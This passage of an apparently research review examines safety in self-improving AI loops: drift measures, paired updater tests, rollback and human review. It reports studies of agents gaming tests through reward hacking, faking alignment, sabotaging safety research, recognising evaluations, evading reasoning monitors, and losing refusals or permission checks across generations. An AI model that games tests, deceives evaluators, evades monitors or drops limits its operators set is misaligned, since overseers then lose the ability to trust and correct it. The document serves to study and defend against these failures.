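The two versions differed by two points in overall accuracy, but the later one predicted acceptance more than twice as often and made quite different mistakes. Two versions later, the agent predicted acceptance for 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The system detected this and planned a correction, with a target of rejecting 55% to 65% of papers.

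Nobody had given the loop that target, and the accuracy figure would not have revealed it. The target was probably a harmless way to restore the balance, but a reviewer should look for new targets of this kind because a loop can begin to optimise for them as ends in themselves.

An operator should record what kinds of mistake a version makes, as well as how many. The operator should also record what the version does, such as the commands it runs, the files it opens and the tools it calls, and how long it takes. A version is worth investigating if it starts to read files outside the task folder, or if its score jumps while it does much less work. Either change could have an innocent explanation, such as a better search tool.

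Operators can test what a system's score depends on by removing something it uses and scoring it again. Pu and colleagues describe evaluations that disable access to stored memories or other inherited material at a fixed point in the run, to estimate how much that material contributes. If a version scores 72 normally and 50 when it can't open a particular cache, much of its score depends on the cache, whatever the agent wrote about its method. The operator can then check whether the cache contains useful notes or the answers to the evaluation.

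Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal intentions that are unclear from their actions. If an agent writes that it will change the test because it can't solve the task, a reviewer has strong evidence of a problem. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, because a model may leave out the real reason for its choice, and because an exploit can look like ordinary work to both the agent and the reviewer.

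Automated monitors can read far more of this material than people can. AgentMonBench, another benchmark that Pu and colleagues describe, measures whether monitors can identify an agent's important decisions, including undisclosed changes to its implementation. Monitors did better in most settings when the record was organised by behaviour and linked each item to its source. But Pu and colleagues also cite audits of AI research agents in which some exploits went undetected despite complete records and repeat runs on held-out tasks.

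There is little evidence about how well such monitors work over many rounds. SEABench, which tests personal assistants that change with experience, evaluated a monitor only on reasoning already collected, so it did not test what happens when the assistants keep evolving with the monitor on. Training a system against a monitor can make the monitor's evidence less reliable, which is a reason to keep its verdicts out of the score used for selection.

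### Statistical drift and the Goal Drift Index

Statistical drift measures compare a system's outputs with those of an earlier version and raise an alarm when the difference is too large. They need no account of what went wrong, so they could in principle catch a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose one for self-improving systems and call it the Goal Drift Index. It has four components, each a distance from the original output:

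- The semantic component compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
- The lexical component compares how often each word or word fragment appears.
- The structural component compares features such as length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code.
- The distributional component compares a whole set of recent embeddings with the original set.

The index is a weighted average:

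GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

The loop should stop if the index exceeds 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the threshold using a few examples that people had labelled as drifting or not. They tested the method with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, truthful answers and school mathematics. The model revised its answers for up to 20 cycles.

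The index sensibly compares each output with the original, so small changes can add up across cycles. But all four components measure features of the output text, which may have little to do with the goal behind it. Adding "not" to "The bridge is safe" reverses the meaning, but the change in vocabulary adds only about 0.013 to the index, and embeddings often place a sentence and its opposite close together. Conversely, doubling the number of lines gives the maximum distance on that structural feature. A model that replaced a wrong answer with a correct one and showed its working could therefore seem to have drifted a long way.

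The results point to the same weakness:

| Tasks | Average index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.320 | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.354 | 170 |

The violations on the truthfulness tasks included 91 fabrications, but the average index on those tasks was only slightly higher than on the others and well below the threshold. An operator who watched only that average would have had little reason to worry. The method's separate checks for specific rules identified the violations.

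The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues included no runs without the safeguards, so it can't establish their conclusion that the safeguards kept drift under control. They also don't report how often the index caught labelled drift or raised a false alarm. The index varied widely between tasks, with an average of 0.335 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so a task one standard deviation above the average would exceed the threshold. It is unclear how many such tasks had a real problem.

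The paper's figures for convergence, the point at which a task's quality stops changing, are also inconsistent. One passage gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% but the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. Another passage gives 91.5%, the main results table gives 91.0%, and a figure caption has 72.5% failing to converge. The number of calibration tasks is six in one place and 18 in another. The paper also reports 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although its rules should have stopped converged tasks early. Some of these inconsistencies may be writing errors, but they are a good reason not to copy the 0.44 threshold.

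The experiment also differs from the loops discussed here, because the model revised answers in response to new prompts, apparently without any change to its weights or code. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't detect a fault already present in the original system, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. They recommend recalibrating the index for new kinds of task.

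A drift measure may still be a low-effort way to choose which outputs people should read. An operator could give the current version and a frozen ancestor the same prompts, then examine the answers that differ most. Simple counts tied to a known concern, such as how often an agent asks permission, are easier to interpret than a combined index, though they don't replace proper tests of safety behaviour. The operator could also plant known faults and harmless rewrites to see how often the measure catches the faults and how often it wrongly flags the rewrites.

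### Paired continuations when the updater can change

If a loop can edit its own updater, a rising score does not show whether the updater has improved. In an example from Chen and colleagues, any updater gains 0.1 when it starts from system A and 0.8 when it starts from system B. If the loop uses its old updater on A and its new one on B, the new updater seems far better, although the two are equally good. A better updater can also make smaller gains because the system is already close to its limit. More data from the same run won't resolve this, because the run never shows what the old updater would have done from the new starting point.

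Pu and colleagues recommend a test called paired continuations, which works as follows:

1. Freeze the current system, including its memory, and make several copies.
2. Give some copies the old updater and the rest the new one, and prevent both updaters from changing during the test.
3. Let all the copies continue with the same tasks, permissions and budget.
4. Score the resulting systems on outside tests that neither updater can see or change.

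If the new updater needs particular memories or tools to work, the operator should test the whole package together.

Paired continuations can also show whether an updater has begun to optimise for the score itself. Suppose that, from the same starting point, the old updater raises the development score by five points and the outside score by four, while the new updater raises them by nine and three respectively. The loop would select the new updater, even though the new updater is slightly worse at producing the improvement people wanted. This comparison needs outside tests that measure whether the system stays within the limits people set, as well as how capable it is.

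The latest version of *Hyperagents* includes a good example. The system has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself and so serves as the updater. Zhang and colleagues first let it evolve on paper review and on designing rewards for simulated robots. They then moved one or both agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent stayed fixed for 50 rounds while it tried to improve the task agent:

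| Evolved part moved to the new job | Median gain on hidden test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The run with neither agent moved and the run with only the meta agent moved start from the same task agent, so they form a paired continuation. Comparing them gives strong evidence that the evolved meta agent was better at this job within 50 rounds. The effect of moving the task agent is much less certain because its interval is wide.

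The original task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain to 0.62 comes from fixing the format. Starting from an agent that already used the right format would better test whether the updater can improve the grading itself. Zhang and colleagues did start one run from an existing grader that scored 0.67, and the evolved updater raised this to 0.70 after 200 rounds. But they report no matching run with the original updater, so it is hard to say how much evolving the updater contributed.

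The advantage also shrank when both systems could keep revising their updaters. After 200 rounds, systems that began with evolved agents scored 0.64 and those that began with the original agents scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved updater may mostly have provided a head start.

Runs with the same number of rounds may still use different amounts of computing. The meta agent can change how many times it calls the language model within each round's time limit, so an evolved one might use more computing per round. Pu and colleagues advise matching the resources used for the continuation and accounting separately for those used to find and check the new updater.

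Such tests are still rare. Of the 90 studies in the review by Chen and colleagues, 26 claimed a better updater, and 23 of those reported some related comparison, nearly always favourable. Only four compared an earlier and a later updater from identical starting systems with matched budgets. Another seven compared a loop whose updater could change with one whose updater stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether allowing changes helped over a whole run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the later updater, because the two loops soon diverge. Chen and colleagues did not count an earlier version of the *Hyperagents* experiment, because it moved the task agent and the meta agent together.

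A paired continuation needs several runs with each updater, preferably from more than one starting system. Testing one run on a thousand tasks can measure its result precisely, but doesn't measure how much another run would differ. When Srikanth and colleagues compared two updaters over three runs each, the results were too close to tell the updaters apart. Because repeated runs are expensive, an operator will usually do better to keep the updater fixed for long stretches and save several proposed changes for one well-powered comparison.

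## Checking that safety behaviour survives each generation

A loop can keep the same task goal for hundreds of generations and still lose the limits people placed on how it pursues that goal. For example, an agent may stop asking before it deletes files, or start sending a user's medical details to an employer. Most benchmarks don't reward such restraint. The theory of goal preservation doesn't help much either, because even its ideal agent preserves only what is in its utility function.

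Selection tends to remove a safety limit that lowers the score. A limit that has no effect on the score can also disappear by chance, because restoring it doesn't raise the score. Suppose each accepted change has a 2% chance of damaging such a limit. After 50 accepted changes, the limit has only a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of being intact, and any damage won't show up in the proxy score.

An agent can also apply a reasonable lesson too widely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent that asked before deleting some benchmark results. The user told it to go ahead without checking, and the agent saved a note that this user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions. The paper pairs notes like this with later high-stakes tasks, such as a payment. In each printed example, the agent took the unsafe action in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it. These are selected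 examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### Losses through memory, workflow, weights and tools

The broadest set of experiments comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let several existing systems improve themselves on ordinary tasks and compared the systems' safety before and after. Two of the tests used the same benchmark of harmful coding requests:

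| What changed | Length of run | Requests refused | Requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 3 rounds | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 20 rounds | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

In the memory test, the agent summarised strategies from its earlier attempts at SWE-bench tasks and could see those summaries when it received the harmful requests. In the workflow test, a loop searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming problems. The winning workflow generated three solutions and combined them in a final step. A reviewer who only read the workflow would probably have approved it, but the final step favoured detailed solutions, and the most detailed response to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

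Changes to the weights caused a slower decline in safety. Shao and colleagues ran 200 steps of Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains on solving them. They measured safety every ten steps, and it fell gradually. In a separate test, an agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites.

Memory can also cause a sudden change. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent seemed safe until round 60 and then became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The decline may have begun earlier, because each check used only ten test queries. An agent that was unsafe on 10% of such queries would show no unsafe behaviour in 35% of checks.

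To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could build a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a similar second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This is good evidence that agents are careless about reusing tools, but it doesn't show a decline in safety from an earlier version.

Simple fixes restored only some of the lost refusals. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's final step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

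### Assistants that complete more tasks and break more rules

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured task gains and safety failures in the same agents. Each agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. It worked through five ordinary tasks, with feedback on whether it had completed them, and could rewrite one part of itself: its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then froze the agent and gave it five safety tests, all of which it could complete without breaking a rule. An unchanged copy took the same tests.

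Across 720 tests with three models, the changed agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. The changed agents failed on safety in 316 tests, while the unchanged agents had no safety failures.

The unchanged agents' failure rate is zero because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged agent passed and the changed agent failed. They also report results for all 3,435 candidate tests they tried, of which the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged agents 24%. This comparison is fairer, but it probably still overstates the difference, because the researchers kept revising tests to produce one.

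Changes to tools caused failures most often, in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. These failures are also harder to spot in an agent's written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught about 90% of the failures caused by instructions or memory but only 54.8% of those caused by tools. An operator therefore needs to inspect what a new tool outputs as well as what the agent writes about the tool.

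### Records of success and records of refusal

Many agents store records of past tasks and look up the most relevant ones for each new task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled such memories only with records of harmless tasks, then gave the agents harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of the harmful requests than before on all three benchmarks.

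Longer prompts alone can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length. On a benchmark of harmful web tasks, the agents carried out these shares of the requests:

| Model | No records | Records of harmless tasks | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
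| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the records therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that the records show an agent how to finish a task but not when to stop. The increase came early in the runs, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

However, part of the increase occurred because the agent became more capable. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases arose because the records corrected formatting errors in the agent's output that had previously stopped it from finishing. In those cases the agent had become better at carrying out harmful requests, but not necessarily more willing to do so. An operator should count refusals and completed harm separately, because an agent that tries to carry out harmful requests but fails can seem safe until its abilities improve.

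Deployed agents also receive harmful requests, so the researchers added records of 50 such tasks. With GPT-4o, records of completed harmful tasks made unsafe actions steadily more common. Records of refusals kept unsafe actions down, even when mixed with records of completed harmful tasks. But the agent then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of them. This agent would look like a clear improvement in a safety check that counts only unsafe actions.

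### Bad habits that survive clean tests

The poisoned-benchmark experiment mentioned earlier gives the most direct evidence about inheritance. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied a modified Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Contaminated benchmarks had left agents from all three systems with the same insecure habit: they wrote code that skipped the check that a website is genuine. The researchers took one such agent from each system and let it evolve further, for four to ten generations, on different benchmarks. They then counted how many of 30 solutions to new, ordinary tasks contained the fault:

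| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contaminated one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One that penalised the habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark rewarded working code, and code that skips the check still works on a genuine website, so the habit survived. The general security benchmark included a task about this fault, but the task's wording often failed to trigger the habit. The agent therefore passed about half the time, which gave selection only a weak signal against the habit.

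The habit disappeared from the tested solutions in two of the systems under the benchmark that penalised it. Only Hyperagents deleted the faulty instruction. SICA kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the insecure one. The exact counts are uncertain because each condition had only one continued run, but the last row differs greatly from the others.

Reviewing each proposed change does not remove the need to test the agent's behaviour. Roesner and Kohno added a language-model security reviewer to SICA and instructed it to veto insecure changes. The reviewer approved the first insecure proposal on the grounds that the change applied only to test environments, and half of the agent's later solutions to ordinary tasks contained the fault. In the next generation, the reviewer required a safer version.

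### When gaming a test leads to wider misbehaviour

A loop that retrains a model's weights may face a broader problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

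A likely explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so training a model to cheat also teaches it the rest of that character. One of Anthropic's remedies, "inoculation prompting", fits this explanation. It tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer implies that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that preventing the cheating and giving the model varied safety training also worked.

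Later studies differ on how general the effect is. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced it with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Inoculation prompting brought the cheating models close to the level of models that had never cheated.

Researchers also tried to keep a model from becoming misaligned when it learned to cheat, by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A candidate's statements about its own values are therefore weak evidence of how further training will change it.

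In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but their wider misbehaviour varied a great deal. One model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in at most 6% of trials on each of the others.

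Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding tasks until both cheated often, but scores on the six tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero. The result was the same when they stated in the training prompt that cheating was completely unacceptable, although they had expected this might make the problem worse. The models aren't immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour.

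In the three studies that found some spread, the researchers told the models about the cheats, in documents or in prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered the cheats themselves, as a model in a self-improvement loop usually would. This is mildly reassuring, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

Ordinary safety tests can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% normal conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the insecure training data. After inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could also trigger misbehaviour. Safety tests for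 a loop should therefore include some in the format of the loop's own tasks.

### How much of the evidence comes from real loops

Much of this evidence comes from systems that are related to self-improvement loops but are not such loops themselves, a distinction Pu and colleagues also draw in their survey.

| Type of system | Evidence | How far it applies to a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores decide which changes survive, or train the weights on self-made tasks | Workflow and self-training tests by Shao and colleagues; Roesner and Kohno | Directly, but from few runs |
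| The agent stores experience or rewrites its instructions and tools as it works | Memory tests by Shao and colleagues; Das and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | Well, if the loop lets such material build up |
| People fine-tune a model or train it by reinforcement learning | MacDiarmid and colleagues; Jose and Stastny; Golechha and colleagues; Yudelson and Ivanov; Dubiński and colleagues | By analogy, and only to loops that retrain weights |

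Hardly any of the systems in the first two rows had to pass a safety test before keeping a change. The experiments are therefore good evidence that safety can decline when nobody checks it, but they provide little evidence of how well a loop with proper checks would preserve it.

### When the model recognises the test

A safety test is less informative if the model knows it is a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

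Comparing a candidate with an older version can mislead if the two differ in how often they recognise tests. Suppose both would break a rule in 10% of real cases, but behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 80% of tests, it will break the rule in 2% of them. If the new version recognises 95%, it will break the rule in only 0.5%. The new version will look four times as safe, although it behaves the same in real use. A loop that rejects every candidate that fails a safety test could therefore select for candidates that recognise tests.

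Operators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work and removing obvious signs of a test, such as implausible names or unusually high stakes. They can also count how often each version mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. If the new version does so more often than the older one, a better safety score is weaker evidence that it is safer in real use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so people should review a random sample of real use as well.

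### What to retest, and when

The experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the loop starts, list the limits that matter and freeze a copy of the original system, including its memory and settings. This copy remains the baseline for the whole run, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.
2. For each limit, write pairs of similar requests. The agent should refuse, ask or hold back on one, and simply do the other. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, has separate labels for unsafe actions, justified refusals and needless refusals, which suit this purpose.
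3. Give the baseline and the candidate the same requests several times, and load the candidate's accumulated memory first.
4. Record refusals, completed harm and failed attempts separately.
5. Reject the candidate if it is clearly worse on any important limit, however much its task score has improved.

Testing every generation with the same requests is important. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory broke more safety rules than an agent without memory on the same stream of emails. But the emails also changed over time, so the running totals of violations could not show how much of the trend came from memory. The researchers therefore ran a fixed set of requests on copies of the memory saved at different points in the stream.

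The number of test requests needed depends on how serious a failure would be. An operator needs 299 independent requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 1% of requests. That many may be worthwhile for testing a limit on deleting customer data but excessive for testing a limit on tone.

Running every test after every change would be slow, and different changes carry different risks:

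| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Stored memories or notes | Asking permission, refusals and privacy, on a regular schedule, since a single event can shift behaviour |
| A new or revised tool | The tool's default settings and its output on sensitive data |
| Standing instructions | The limits the new text could override, including in tasks it was not written for |
| The workflow | Refusals by the whole system, since each step may look harmless alone |
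| Model weights | Every limit, including in prompts that resemble the training tasks |
| The updater or the tests | Every limit, on the system that results after several trial cycles |

If a provider updates the underlying model, the baseline changes and the operator has to measure it again. Small changes can also interact, so it makes sense to run the full set of tests at fixed intervals, even if no single change seems to call for it.

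Operators also have to decide whether the loop should select on safety tests. Roesner and Kohno's results support doing so, since the habit declined only when a benchmark penalised it. But a safety test used for selection becomes another proxy score. A reasonable compromise is to use one set of safety tests in the acceptance rule and keep a second set, with different wording and situations, out of the loop.

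## Undoing bad changes and deciding what may run unattended

Some bad changes will get past any acceptance rule or set of safety tests, so an operator must also be able to undo them. Wang and Qi propose three ways to measure how well an operator can do this, and a rule for deciding which changes can go live without a person's approval.

### Three measures of recoverability

Suppose a loop adds a line to an airline agent's prompt telling it to confirm every cancellation, and the line makes the agent worse at other tasks. The first measure, re-approval, is whether undoing the change requires a new verdict from the verifier. If the operator kept the old prompt, they can restore it without one. Otherwise, the loop has to generate a replacement, which must pass the same verifier that approved the bad line.

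The other two measures use a fixed set of tasks that the agent either passes or fails. Restoration fidelity is the share of tasks with the same result after the undo as before the change. Blast radius is the share of tasks whose result changed while the bad version was live.

To allow for ordinary variation between runs, Wang and Qi also compared the unchanged agent with itself. Their experiments used prompt edits to an airline customer-service agent:

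| Measurement | With the change or undo | Unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same results after restoring the stored prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Same results after a regenerated undo (three undos) | 75%, 83%, 90% | 98% |
| Results altered while a change was live (three changes) | 24%, 28%, 24% | 8% |

The first result was expected, since the restored prompt was identical to the original. In the second test, the researchers hid the old prompt and had the optimiser write an undo without it. The three undos fell short of normal variation by an average of 16 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the three were close rewrites of one another and the verifier rejected them all, so none would have gone live. Fidelity also counts every difference as a loss, even an improvement. The regenerated versions solved 52% to 57% of the tasks and the original solved 62%, but the difference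 was not statistically significant.

The live changes altered 17% of results beyond normal variation. Across the three changes, 20 results went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average pass rate barely changed, and an operator who watched only that average would have missed the effect. Rolling back the changes would not repair these results, because in real use the customer would already have received the answer or lost the booking. The changes may also have affected tasks that were not chosen for measurement.

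### The rule and what it leaves out

Under Wang and Qi's rule, a change may go live without a person only if it meets two conditions:

1. The operator has kept the old version, so that undoing the change needs no new approval.
2. Someone has measured the verifier's strength (its agreement with a trusted reference), and it is high enough for the harm a bad change could do.

If either condition fails or is unknown, the platform holds the change rather than rejecting it as worse. It records what is missing so that a person can see which changes are waiting and why.

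The two conditions, a strong verifier and easy rollback, protect against different failures. Even a strong verifier makes mistakes, and they may be permanent if the old version is gone. Easy rollback doesn't make up for a weak verifier, because undoing bad changes doesn't help the loop find good ones.

The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't limit how much damage a change can do. A prompt edit that leads an agent to issue wrong refunds could meet both conditions, even though restoring the old prompt would not recover the money. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before enabling a change and controlling them more strictly.

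An operator can also release a change to a small share of users first. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, a bad change with a 17% blast radius alters about 510 results in three days. If the change reaches only 5% of tasks, it alters about 26 in the same period, although the operator may take longer to notice the problem.

### Four kinds of change

Applied to four common changes, the rule gives these verdicts:

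| Change | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | May run unattended if the verifier is strong enough | The operator keeps the old text | Experiments on undoing prompt edits |
| Tool edit | The same | The operator keeps the old definition | Definitions only |
| Weight update | Needs a person | The old weights remain available, but the verifier is a model judge that may fail silently | Definitions only |
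| Edit to the verifier | Needs a person, at least until someone measures its strength again | The old measurement no longer applies | Definitions only |

Even for prompt edits, the experiments tested undoing changes more thoroughly than they tested the rule. Wang and Qi drew the rule from one platform, applied it after the fact, and did not compare a loop that followed it with one that didn't.

The conclusion about tool edits needs the most qualification. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had a language model make 600 changes to the scaffold around an agent. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) failed a check that applied the change and its undo from many different starting states. None of the failures came from tasks that only changed configuration settings. To undo a timeout change from 30 to 60 seconds, for instance, the system only needs a record of the original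 value.

Other changes have more effects to undo. If an edit adds a filter to a chain of processing steps, the undo has to restore the order of the chain. If it also opens a network connection, the undo has to close it. The original set of undo commands could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes, even when a program with privileged information chose the commands. A larger set could reverse 191 when more of the earlier state was recorded beforehand. Operators can therefore usually reverse tool edits if they plan for it, but keeping the old definition may not be enough. A tested recovery procedure should also cover the agent's memory, tool versions and routing.

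Whether a weight update can be undone depends on what the operator keeps. Wang and Qi's platform can switch back to the previous adapter, a small set of weights added to a model, so its weight updates fail only the second condition, having a strong verifier. If someone fine-tunes a model in place and keeps no earlier copy, the change needs human oversight however strong the verifier is. The rule would let a weight update run unattended if the operator kept the old weights and had a strong verifier. That seems too permissive, because a weight update can affect behaviour that the verifier never tests.

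Wang and Qi have no separate category for edits to the verifier, so this verdict is based on how they treat outdated strength measurements. Restoring the old verifier is easy, but it doesn't remove the changes that the faulty one accepted.

### When other versions descend from the bad one

The same problem arises whenever a loop has built on a bad version. Restoring an earlier version stops the bad one from running, but the fault may remain in later versions and in any memories, skills or training data derived from the bad one. In a loop that keeps an archive, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a faulty version could also produce new candidates long after the operator stopped using it.

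Attacks on agents that write their own skills show how far a fault can spread. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents copied patterns from eight planted malicious skills into 31 to 64 new ones, depending on the model. In another experiment, 80% of the attacks that worked through learned skills survived the deletion of the records those skills came from. An accidental fault could spread in the same way.

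Recovery therefore has to cover the whole lineage:

1. Put a safe version into use. It must pass the current tests, since an old pass may no longer be valid. If no version passes, pause the system.
2. Trace the lineage. Find the change that introduced the fault and list everything that derives from it, including cached copies. If the fault was in the verifier, list every change it accepted.
3. Quarantine the descendants, so that they can neither run nor serve as parents. Deleting them immediately could destroy the evidence of how the fault spread.
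4. Retest them with a test that triggers the fault, and rescore the archive. Release the versions that pass, and repair or discard the others.
5. Resume the loop, then repeat the same tests after a set number of rounds.

The second step depends on records made before anything went wrong. Pu and colleagues recommend recording each item's source, parents, permissions and dependencies. An operator can quarantine only the descendants they can trace through these records, so anyone who claims recovery should state what the search for descendants covered.

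*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recovery. Language models repeatedly edited programs that had to check permission before acting. The original program checked every time, while some faster versions stored the answer until the user's access token changed. The researchers then introduced a way to withdraw permission without changing the token. The original program still worked correctly, but those faster versions kept acting without permission.

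Updating the tests was not enough to remove the unsafe programs. In 22 of 48 runs, the loop kept selecting an unsafe program because it still used the program's old score, even though every affected archive contained a correct one. When the researchers rescored the archives and let the search continue, all 48 runs ended with programs that were correct on the main tests, though three were still unsafe on a separate set of tests.

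Keeping the incumbent after a rejection, which worked well in the Atari experiments, can also prolong a failure. In 14 cases, the incumbent and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the incumbent left all 14 systems unsafe, while returning to the original program made them safe.

The version the model edited next also mattered. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were unsafe after six generations when the model edited the failed version, compared with one when it edited the original. Most of the gap came from one model, Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models repaired more of the faults. A clean ancestor still seems the better default starting point for a repair. Going back can also preserve some gains. In the main study, runs that fell back on versions passing the current tests ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of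 testing.

Zhang and colleagues used tests they assumed to be correct and an editing model that never changed, so a real loop could be harder to repair. Few other studies follow a system after its repair. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and concluded that evidence on repairing descendants and then resuming adaptation "remains sparse". They compared 12 groups of evaluations and found that two partly tested rollback and none tested it fully. A system that passes its tests just after a repair may still fail later, since inherited faults can survive several generations of clean tests. Nobody has established how often repaired loops fail again over hundreds of generations.

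### The limits of human sign-off

Changes that can't run unattended go to a person, but a loop can produce more changes than people can read. At ten minutes each, 300 changes a day would take 50 hours to review. Holding changes until someone can review them slows the loop, while rushing the reviews makes approval less reliable.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in open-source projects in 2025. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect habit and a growing workload, but they did not measure code quality,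 and better code from the agents may explain some of the rise in approvals.

An experiment with known dangers gives clearer evidence that people miss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

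Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and they judged single commands rather than changes to an agent. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of the agent's permission requests but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. This suggests that people examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, although they may also reject a harmless plan because they want something else. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

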